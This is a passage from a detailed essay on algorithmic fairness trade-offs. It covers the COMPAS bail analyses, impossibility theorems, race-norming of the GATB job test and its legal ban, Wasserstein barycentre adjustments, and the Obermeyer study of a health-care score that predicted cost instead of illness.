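2. The court releases those ten. On average, nine of them would not have committed a violent crime, so the group now has nine fewer false positives.
3. The court then detains people with a 40% risk until the number of false positives is back where it was. Each one adds 0.6 false positives, so the court can detain 15.
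4. The false positive rate has not changed, so the constraint still holds. The court detains five more people than before, but it prevents six violent crimes where it used to prevent one. Utility rises by 5 − 5c, which is positive because c is less than 1.

Swaps like this improve any rule that lacks a threshold for each group, so the best rule must use one for each group. The same argument applies if a court tolerates a small gap between the false positive rates.

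### The estimated cost

To measure the loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's records of 3,377 defendants, 1,918 of them black and 1,459 white. Each defendant had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years outside jail and prison without such an arrest. The researchers trained a logistic regression risk model on all the available information except race. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender as riskier 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model.

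Every rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated 5 or higher. Fixing this share also fixes c, since c is the risk of the lowest-risk person the unconstrained rule detains. The researchers randomly split the data 100 times, each time using 70% of the defendants to fit the model and find the thresholds, and the other 30% to measure the results. They then averaged the results across the splits.

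| Constraint | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar records | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" means that the court would release the person under a single threshold. Each rule detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, about 51 of those 300 are low-risk, and 51 riskier people are released instead. Each exchange raises expected violent crime only by the difference in risk between the two people, so replacing 17% of the detainees raises violent crime by less than 17%.

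The third constraint compares defendants with a similar number of prior convictions (none, one or two, three or four, or at least five). It reduces public safety the least because it allows racial gaps in detention that come from differences in prior convictions. The size of the reduction depends heavily on which characteristics count as legitimate grounds for different treatment, and if all of them count, the constraint has no effect.

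The single threshold also produces large racial disparities. It detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The percentages in the table are rough because they rest on few arrests. About 16% of the people in ProPublica's full violent-crime sample were arrested for a violent crime. At that rate, a test set of about 1,000 defendants contains about 160 such people, and the court detains many of them. A 4% rise in crime by those released is therefore at most six or seven arrests. Averaging over 100 splits reduces the effect of chance in how the data are split, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from drawing every split from the same 3,377 people.

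A court has other ways to reduce the harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, which lowers error rates, or raising the threshold for everyone, so that the court jails fewer people of every race by mistake. Community supervision could also replace jail for some risky defendants, which would make each mistake less harmful. All three are compatible with a single threshold. Thresholds that differ by race would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because a court could then release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one.

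### Unequal errors under a single threshold

More black defendants in Broward County had high risk scores, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with simulated populations that a single threshold can produce unequal error rates even when two groups have the same average risk.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each have an average risk of 20% of committing a violent crime. In group A, 60 people have a 10% risk and 40 have a 35% risk. In group B, 80 people have a 15% risk and 20 have a 40% risk. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 30% detains 40 people from A and 20 from B. Each group contains 80 people who would not commit a violent crime. The court detains 40 × 0.65 = 26 of them in A and 20 × 0.6 = 12 in B, so the false positive rates are 32.5% and 15%.

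False positive rates differ between groups because they depend on how many people are above the threshold and how far above it they are. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It makes a gap in these rates weak evidence that a court holds one group to a stricter standard. It also means that a fairness constraint would usually still reduce public safety even if base rates were equal.

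### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

When base rates differ, fairness criteria also conflict with one another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same holds for people who do not reoffend.

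The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average score of its reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. The group's overall average score is then p · a + (1 − p) · b. If the score is calibrated, this average must equal p, which gives

p · (1 − a) = (1 − p) · b.

If a and b are the same in both groups, then p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a) is also the same, so the base rates are equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a = 1 and b = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

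Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for decisions. Her equation links a group's false positive rate (FPR) to its base rate p, its true positive rate (TPR) and its positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend:

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · TPR.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of defendants with high scores reoffended and 60% of reoffenders had high scores. The false positive rate would then be about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Different base rates can therefore create a gap in false positive rates even when a high score predicts reoffending equally well in both groups. Under COMPAS the gap was wider, at 45% against 23%, because the score also identified a larger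 share of black reoffenders.

The equation explains why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers, but not which criterion a court should care about. Chouldechova points out that if high-risk defendants receive harsher penalties, unequal error rates result in harsher penalties on average for one group, even among people who would not reoffend.

### How much unfairness is left to share out

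The impossibility results leave open how large the remaining violations must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, though not necessarily in each group. For an outcome that either happens or does not, they prove that

imbalance among positives + imbalance among negatives + miscalibration = MSE × difference in group share.

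Imbalance is the gap between the two groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' actual outcome rates at the same score. Each gap's weight is larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented. MSE, or mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. The last term is one group's share of the people with the positive outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

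In the example of the lender with 200 applicants, all scores are 0.8 or 0.2 and match the true probabilities, so the MSE is 0.16. Group A makes up 61.0% of those who would repay and 42.4% of those who would default, a difference of 0.186. The budget is therefore 0.16 × 0.186, or about 0.030. Because the scores are calibrated in each group, imbalance has to account for all of it. Among people who would repay, the average score is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, and this gap contributes 0.018 after weighting. Among people who would default, the averages are 0.32 and 0.24, and this gap contributes the other 0.012.

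A more accurate score has less total unfairness. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin found this pattern when they applied standard debiasing tools to the COMPAS data. The tools reduced one kind of unfairness, increased another and tended to raise the total.

They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This is compatible with the losses in the bail study because the two results measure different things. A court that cares only about false positive rates can still reduce that gap by accepting less public safety, and it may accept the resulting miscalibration too. The budget is also a net figure, in which a bias against one group can cancel out a bias in its favour, so individual violations can be large even when the total is small. For outcomes with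 more than two values, such as the cost of a crime, the link to accuracy is looser, and a score can sometimes satisfy both calibration and balance.

### Attempts to satisfy both criteria

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. Suppose a court's cut-off is a 54% risk of reoffending, and it wants a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. If 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffend, then about 68% of the black defendants rated high risk would reoffend, and about 56% of the white ones. Among those rated low risk, the figures would be about 37% and 27%. The designer can use these four percentages as the scores, because they are calibrated and a single cut-off of 54% separates high from low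 risk in both groups.

This works whenever the cut-off falls between the high and low figures in each group. More informative data make that easier, because they widen the range of error rates that both groups can reach. Reich and Vijaykumar's full method keeps the scores as close as possible to the originals. They applied it to COMPAS with a cut-off of 0.54 and removed the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

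The method loses information by moving some people at random to scores further from their true risk, so the court makes some decisions that it would not make with better information. In a test on loan data, equalising true positive rates raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532, and adding calibration did not raise it further. The method therefore resolves a conflict between fairness criteria but not the conflict between fairness and utility. The same mechanism makes redlining possible, since a designer can change who falls above a cut-off by making calibrated scores less precise. Here the purpose is to equalise error rates, but defendants still receive less precise assessments than the data allow.

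A more radical proposal is to change the base rates themselves. In Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, people decide whether to obey a rule by weighing the cost of obeying against the effect on how the authorities will classify them. A person complies if the cost is at most

r · (TPR − FPR),

where r is the stakes, meaning how much a favourable decision is worth. TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, and FPR is the chance for someone who does not. The authorities first equalise these error rates across groups by post-processing. They then adjust the stakes for each group until the same share of both groups complies. Once base rates are equal, the conflict disappears.

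In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. If the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 0.5 and the stakes are 2 for everyone, 84% of the first group and 50% of the second comply. Raising the second group's compliance to 84% requires stakes of 4, so the same decision has twice the consequences for its members. Penn and Patty prove that equalizing compliance requires unequal stakes if complying is systematically more costly for one group. In other cases equal stakes can be enough, although sometimes only by discouraging people from complying.

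The model suits tax audits better than bail. It assumes that people choose how to behave expecting to be classified afterwards. Judges make bail decisions before the conduct they are trying to predict, and they rely heavily on a criminal record the defendant can no longer change.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce public safety in Broward County depend on arrest records, which understate the risk that white defendants pose if police are less likely to arrest them for the same offences. A constraint that leads the court to detain more white defendants could then appear to reduce public safety more than it does, because the records miss some of the crimes that detaining them would prevent.

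Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this bias is less of a concern for serious offences, and their study counts only violent crime. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who noted that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is consistent with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. This makes the figures for violent crime more credible than figures for minor offences would be, but the evidence concerns national records, not policing in Broward County. Two-year re-arrest also covers a longer period than most pretrial detention, so it includes crimes that detention until trial would not have prevented.

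Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a further fault in the records. ProPublica collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they were scored by 1 April 2014. It correctly left out defendants scored later who had no new arrest, but it kept those who had one. This added 998 reoffenders to the main file. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend.

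Barenstein found the same fault in the violent-crime file, and the 2017 study selected its defendants by a rule of the same form, so its model probably overstates the risk of violent crime. The percentage increases in the table may be less affected, because the extra reoffenders raise the amount of crime under every rule. But a court that copied the model's thresholds would detain people who are less dangerous than their scores suggest.

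### The unobserved outcomes of detained people

Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The 2017 study includes only people who spent two years out of custody or were arrested for a violent offense within that time. It therefore excludes many defendants who spent long periods in custody, even though a detention rule has to work for them too.

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, define error rates by what would happen if the court released everyone. Their criterion, counterfactual equalised odds, requires the chance of a high-risk rating to be the same in each group among people who would reoffend if released, and also among people who would not. They estimate detained defendants' outcomes from released defendants with similar characteristics, and also use the estimated probability that each person was detained.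 They change some high and low ratings at random, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and original rating. A linear program finds the probabilities that meet the fairness limits with the fewest errors.

Applied to COMPAS, the method reduced the estimated gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants from 0.24 to 0.05. It changed 9% of the ratings and raised the error rate from 0.36 to 0.39. Requiring exactly equal rates raised the error rate to about 0.40. These losses in accuracy are moderate, but much of the reduction in the gap came from wrongly rating more white defendants high-risk. The method changed 9% of black defendants' high ratings to low and 23% of white defendants' low ratings to high. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the share rated high-risk rose from 24% to 42% for white defendants and fell by only four percentage points for black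 defendants.

An adjustment of this kind could make the ratings more accurate. Designers usually train risk scores on observed outcomes, which reflect past decisions to detain or release. The scores may therefore be poor predictors of what would happen if every defendant were released, and a constraint based on those hypothetical outcomes could improve them. In the COMPAS data, however, estimated accuracy fell after the adjustment.

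The estimates assume that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics and COMPAS rating, those whom judges detained would have been as likely to reoffend, if released, as those they released. The data cannot confirm this. Mishler and colleagues had only race, sex, age group, number of prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge. A judge may also have seen things the records leave out, such as threats to a witness or a family ready to provide a home. If judges detained the people who were more dangerous than their records suggest, estimates based on the released defendants understate the risk of releasing the detained ones. The data also did not show who was released before trial, so the researchers counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. They present the COMPAS results as an illustration of the method.

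## The US job aptitude test whose scores were adjusted by race

The losses estimated for lenders and courts come from rules that researchers simulated on old records, but in the 1980s the US government adjusted real scores by race. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supplied state job centres with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which tests reasoning, perception and manual skill. About 30 state agencies used it to assess some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. The department encouraged these agencies to grade Black and Latino applicants only against others in their own group, which became known as race-norming.

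The Employment Service turned each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then turned each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group: Black, Hispanic or "other", which mostly meant white and Asian. In the skilled trades, for example, a score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th (Gottfredson, 1994, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*). For accountants, nurses and engineers, the same score gave percentiles of 87, 74 and 47, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. Job centres sent applicants to employers in order of percentile, and employers saw the percentile but not the group.

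The Employment Service wanted more employers to use the test, but the law was an obstacle. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court had ruled that employers could not use a test with a disparate impact, meaning one that led them to select some racial groups at lower rates, unless they could show that the test was related to the job. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on the GATB, so the average Black applicant was at about the 16th percentile of white applicants. Hispanic applicants scored about half a standard deviation below white applicants. Gottfredson, who opposed the adjustment, explains that the Employment Service expected employers to avoid the test if scores were unadjusted and to balance their workforces by methods that harmed productivity more than the adjustment did.

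The Department of Justice considered the practice discrimination against white applicants and threatened to sue. In 1986 the two sides agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had examined it. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of the committee's report, traces the dispute to two ideas of equality. Opponents of the adjustment held that equal treatment requires the government to ignore race. Its defenders distinguished between racial classifications that exclude people and those that include them.

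### Good workers with low scores

The committee's report, which Hartigan and Wigdor edited in 1989, supported adjusting scores. The argument, in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, starts from the test's limited ability to predict job performance. GATB scores correlate at about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of performance, so someone who scores one standard deviation above average tends to perform only 0.3 standard deviations above average. Likewise, if Black applicants score one standard deviation lower on average, the test predicts that they will perform only 0.3 standard deviations worse. The course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* puts the observed gap in job performance at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

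An employer who ranks people by score therefore treats the groups as differing much more than they do in job performance. Suppose scores and performance follow the bell curve, and a job centre sets its cut-off so that it refers the top 20% of white applicants. Among applicants who would do the job at least as well as the average white applicant, it refers about 27% of those who are white and only about 6% of those who are Black. The rates differ even though the test in this example is calibrated. The cut-off also excludes low-scoring white applicants who would be good at the job, but a smaller share of white applicants have low scores.

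The committee aimed for what it called performance fairness, meaning that equally good workers should have the same chance of a referral, whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues later called much the same idea equal opportunity. The committee compared performance fairness with fairness in prediction using a study of 136 employed carpenters who took the test.

| | White, failed test | White, passed | Black, failed test | Black, passed |
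|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

On the test, 15% of good white carpenters and 50% of good Black carpenters failed. Of all the carpenters who passed, 13% of white carpenters and 38% of Black carpenters were poor workers. The first comparison favours white carpenters and the second favours Black carpenters. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over COMPAS in the same way 27 years later. The committee took the second comparison as evidence that the test overpredicted Black carpenters' performance. But an unbiased test could produce part of that gap, because white carpenters who passed probably had higher scores than Black carpenters who passed. The sample is also small, and the committee chose both cut-offs arbitrarily.

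The committee's theory says how large an adjustment performance fairness requires. Let m be the gap in average scores and r the correlation between score and performance within each group, with both measured in standard deviations. Average performance then differs by r · m. Now take two people, one from each group, who perform equally well. The one from the lower-scoring group is r · m further above their own group's average performance, so their expected score is r · (r · m) further above their own group's average score. That makes up r²m of the gap, and the rest remains:

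m − r²m = (1 − r²) · m.

With r = 0.3 and m = 1, a worker from the lower-scoring group scores on average 0.91 standard deviations lower than an equally good worker from the other group. Adding 0.91 to the lower-scoring group's scores removes this difference. With a perfect test, r would be 1 and the adjustment would be zero.

Within-group percentiles add the whole gap, 1 instead of 0.91, so the two adjustments are nearly the same for a test this weak. Demographic parity and equal opportunity therefore require almost the same adjustment here, whereas in the credit data demographic parity cost the lender four times as much profit as equal opportunity did. In the job centre example, percentiles would raise the referral rate of good Black workers from 6% to 29%, slightly above the 27% for good white workers.

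The committee recommended keeping some adjustment of this kind, with a slight preference for percentiles because they are easier to use. It also asked the department to study a compromise that would refer everyone who qualified on either the adjusted or the unadjusted ranking. Under this compromise, no white applicant would lose a referral, although each would face more competition for the job. The committee also recommended showing employers and applicants both the percentile, with the comparison group named, and the chance of above-average performance. For example, a Black applicant at the 84th percentile of Black test-takers and a white applicant at the 50th percentile of white test-takers would each have a 50% chance of performing above average.

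### The estimated loss in worker performance

To estimate how much the adjustment reduced accuracy, the committee compared the correlation between score and job performance before and after adjustment. It assumed that 30% of applicants belonged to a minority group and scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average, and that job centres referred 20% of the majority. In one scenario, a given score predicted the same performance in both groups. In the other, based on evidence from 72 studies, Black workers performed slightly worse than white workers with the same score.

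| Referral rule | Correlation, same prediction | Minority referred | Correlation, different prediction | Minority referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted scores | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Within-group percentiles | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Performance-based adjustment | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

The correlation falls by about 10% in the first scenario and 20% in the second. Rounding exaggerates the first figure. Under the committee's assumptions, the correlation falls from 0.216 to 0.199, or just under 8%. The committee concluded that the harm to minority applicants from unadjusted scores was "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance.

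A formula that Brogden published in 1946 turns these correlations into money. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, another chapter of the report, an employer who hires by test score instead of at random gains

r · s · A

per worker per year. Here s is the standard deviation of workers' productivity, which the committee put at about 20% of wages for jobs like these, and A is the average standardised score of the people hired. For an employer who takes the top fifth of applicants, A is 1.40. A fall in r from 0.22 to 0.20 then costs 0.02 × 20% × 1.40, or about 0.6% of wages. In the second scenario the cost is 1.4%. The loss grows as employers become choosier, and the committee thought it trivial with three applicants for each job but much larger with 10 or 20.

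John Hunter, whose research the Department of Labor used to promote the test, had estimated that selection by test score could raise productivity by almost $80 billion a year. The committee found $1.5 billion to $10 billion more plausible. Even that gain would go to employers who used the test at the expense of other employers, because low scorers also find jobs somewhere. Adjusting scores likewise costs the economy less than it costs an individual employer, because a high scorer who misses one referral usually works for another employer.

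The committee considered other ways to refer more minority applicants. Choosing at random among applicants who scored above a minimum lost much more of the test's predictive value and still left large gaps in referral rates. Test designers could also drop the questions on which groups differ most, as Illinois did with its licensing exam for insurance agents after a lawsuit. The gap between Black and white candidates there narrowed only modestly, and the committee expected the method to make tests less reliable.

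### The adjustment that loses least

Two papers from 2020 show that within-group percentiles are more than a convenient choice. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, start from the best possible prediction of an outcome such as performance or salary. They ask how to give every group the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity at every cut-off at once, while changing the predictions as little as possible. They measure the change by its average square, which equals the rise in squared prediction error. The best adjustment takes three steps:

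1. Find the person's percentile within their own group.
2. Look up the prediction at that percentile in each group.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

Suppose one group makes up 20% of the population and another makes up the other 80%. A model predicts a salary of $40,000 for someone at the 60th percentile of the first group and $50,000 for someone at the 60th percentile of the second. The adjusted prediction for everyone at the 60th percentile of either group is the weighted average, 0.2 × $40,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $48,000.

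Keeping people in order within their group loses the least accuracy, because reversing any pair increases the squared error. Suppose two people's original predictions are a < b and the two new values available are v < u. Giving u to the first person and v to the second adds 2(b − a)(u − v) to the squared error compared with keeping them in order. Each percentile then needs a single new value for all groups. The best choice is the weighted mean of the groups' original predictions at that percentile, because it has the smallest average squared distance from them.

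This common distribution is called the Wasserstein barycentre. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average squared gap between their values at the same percentile. The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest weighted average of squared distances to the groups' distributions. Le Gouic and colleagues prove that this smallest average equals the squared error that demographic parity adds. The result assumes that predictions vary continuously within each group, so that no large number of people share one value.

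Ranking applicants by barycentre score puts them in the same order as ranking them by within-group percentile. The Employment Service had therefore chosen, 40 years earlier, the ranking produced by the adjustment that loses the least accuracy. Gottfredson also concedes that within-group scoring is the race-conscious method that harms prediction least when the goal is racial parity.

The loss takes a simple form if the groups' predictions have distributions of the same shape, with one group lower by D. Let p be the share of people in the lower group. The barycentre raises everyone in that group by (1 − p)D and lowers everyone else by pD. The average squared change is

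p · (1 − p)²D² + (1 − p) · p²D² = p(1 − p)D².

For a test like the GATB, suppose that scores and performance both have a variance of 1 within each group, and that each extra point on the test predicts 0.3 more points of performance. Also suppose that the minority is 20% of applicants and scores 1 point lower on average. The predictions then have a variance of 0.3² = 0.09 within each group, and D is 0.3. Before adjustment, the test explains 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.1044 of the variance in performance. Adjustment removes the second term, 0.0144, or about 14% of the variance explained.

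The adjustment loses 14% of the variance in performance that the test explained, which was only about a tenth of the total. The correlation between score and performance falls by about 7%, from 0.321 to 0.298. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants by adjusted score, the average hire performs 0.47 standard deviations above the majority average instead of 0.50, and the minority's share of hires rises from 3% to 20%. The barycentre formula covers only squared error, so the loss for a particular decision has to be calculated from the cut-off, as here.

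### Estimation and partial adjustment

Nobody knows the true distributions in practice, so Chzhen and colleagues estimate them from records of people's characteristics and groups, which need not include outcomes. They also add a tiny random amount to each prediction to break ties. If each group has at least N records, the largest gap between the groups' shares below any cut-off averages at most 6/√(N + 1), which is 6 percentage points for 10,000 records. This bound holds however poor the original model is, although a poor model still gives poor predictions after adjustment.

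The guarantee holds only if the records come from the same population as the people who will receive scores. The Employment Service used pooled samples of workers who already had different jobs. When the committee applied the percentiles to 72 jobs, with cut-offs that accepted half of the non-minority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%. The committee advised the department to measure the gap among applicants for the same job and then average over jobs. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the theory in a similar way, using a separate barycentre for each value of a further characteristic.

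An employer can also move scores only part of the way. If everyone moves a fraction a of the distance to the barycentre, each squared change is multiplied by a², so the loss is a²p(1 − p)D². Closing half the gap therefore produces a quarter of the loss from closing all of it, or 0.0036 instead of 0.0144 in the worked example. Closing the last part of the gap adds the most loss, as it did for the lender whose cut-offs moved further and further from break-even.

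In an early test of partial adjustment, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues adjusted the data before training any model. For each characteristic, such as hours worked, they moved every group's values towards a common distribution while keeping people in the same order within their group. This distribution used the median of the groups' values at each percentile, whereas the barycentre uses the weighted mean. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how far the values moved. On income and credit data, models trained on more heavily adjusted data selected the groups at more similar rates but were less accurate. The method adjusts each characteristic separately, so combinations of characteristics can still differ between groups. Like within-group percentiles, it requires knowing everyone's group, although some later methods need this only during training.

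### The objections to the committee's case

Gottfredson accuses the committee of counting only the errors that supported its conclusion. Using the data on carpenters, she simulates an adjustment that lets good Black workers pass about as often as good white ones. Six more good Black carpenters pass, but so do 12 more poor ones, and the test classifies 26 of the 45 Black carpenters correctly, down from 32. These figures depend on a tiny sample and on her assumptions about who moves above the cut-off. She is right that accuracy falls, though, because an employer using a weak test cannot raise the scores of good workers alone.

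She also points out that the adjustment mostly helps Black and Hispanic applicants who already score well for their group, while the committee justified it by pointing to low scorers whom employers wrongly reject. When places are limited, each additional referral displaces a white or Asian applicant with a higher score. The committee proposed the compromise that combines the two rankings because of this harm, but it left the displaced applicants' interests out of its calculations.

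Gottfredson argues that the committee's statistical corrections made the GATB look weaker than it was, and Hunter had put its correlation with job performance at 0.5. If the worked example used 0.5 instead of 0.3, the barycentre formula implies that adjustment would still lose 14% of the variance explained, but the absolute loss would nearly triple, from 0.0144 to 0.04. Performance fairness would then require closing 75% of the gap in scores, so within-group percentiles would clearly close too much of it.

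The committee wrote that the unequal errors gave "scientific grounds" for adjusting minority scores. Its calculations do show that adjustment reduced accuracy only slightly if the test predicted job performance as weakly as the committee believed. But statistics cannot determine whether fairness requires equal chances for good workers in each group or equal chances for everyone with the same expected performance. The committee says elsewhere in the report that psychometrics alone cannot settle fair use of the test.

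### Adjusted scores under American and European law

The Department of Labor proposed in July 1990 to suspend the use of the GATB for referrals while it improved the test, according to its *Assessment Research and Development Program GATB Improvement Project* (1993). Congress was debating a civil rights bill at the time. Gottfredson recounts that the committee's definition of fairness had entered the legislative history of an earlier version, which the president vetoed. Sponsors of the new bill, trying to show that it did not impose quotas, accepted a ban on adjusting scores, which became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. That December, the department's *Policy on Selection and Referral Techniques for Employment and Training Programs* (1991) told the agencies and contractors the department funded to stop using within-group scores and any other adjustment by race or ethnicity. They could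 keep using the test, but not as the only basis for a referral.

The ban is now in section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*. Employers may not adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the barycentre method and group-specific thresholds for such tests. The text makes no exception for accuracy, so it also appears to forbid corrections to a test that overpredicts or underpredicts one group's performance. However, the Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) found no unambiguous sign that the ban on separate cut-offs was meant to prohibit "expanded certification", in which a state widens the list of candidates by sending employers additional names from under-represented groups.

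The same section of the U.S. Code contains the disparate impact rule from *Griggs*. Even an employer who shows that a test is job-related and consistent with business necessity can lose the case by refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. An employer whose test produces unequal results can therefore replace the test or justify it, but cannot equalise the scores.

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close workers' complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits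 under Title VII, the part of civil rights law that covers employment. The ban on adjusting test scores also remains in place, because it does not depend on these policies.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, though lending has no separate ban on adjusted test scores. Cut-offs that differ by race, like those Hardt and colleagues simulated, would ordinarily violate the Act. Whether the Act also covers disparate impact is disputed, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove it from the regulations. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, does cover disparate impact.

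European Union law also forbids direct discrimination. It forbids indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, unless the employer or lender can justify the practice objectively. It leaves more room for positive action. The EU Court of Justice has allowed public employers to prefer women over equally qualified men, as long as they consider each candidate individually, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured candidates with lower qualifications. A general adjustment of scores by group would probably fail for the same reason. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process data on ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but it does not authorise employers to apply different cut-offs to different groups.

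## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

The losses calculated for lenders, courts and employers all depend on the recorded label, which may differ from the true target. The label and the target differed widely in a commercial score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019) compared the score's inputs and predictions with the patients' later health, which outsiders can rarely do for a commercial product.

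The extra care is called high-risk care management. Dedicated nurses coordinate the treatment of patients with complex illnesses, who also get additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, they look for the patients with the greatest needs and assume those patients will benefit most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

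The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

### Sicker patients with the same score

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues associate these gaps with mortality differences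 of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

The cause was the score's label, which was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The manufacturer had trained the score to predict these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for costs, and a hospital that checked it only against costs would have found little wrong.

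But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Hospitals spent less on them for specialists and inpatient surgery, and more for emergency visits and dialysis. Poverty can keep even insured patients away from doctors, because they live too far away or cannot leave work or children. Discrimination and mistrust may reduce care further. In a randomised trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. These barriers lower spending without making patients healthier, so a score that accurately predicts cost ranks Black patients too low for their needs.

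### Ranking patients by illness

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score that ranked Black and white patients correctly by illness. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients to be swapped were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

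No real score could be expected to reach that figure, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the score is calculated. The simulation also only replaces white patients with Black patients, so a very ill white patient whom the score missed never gets a place.

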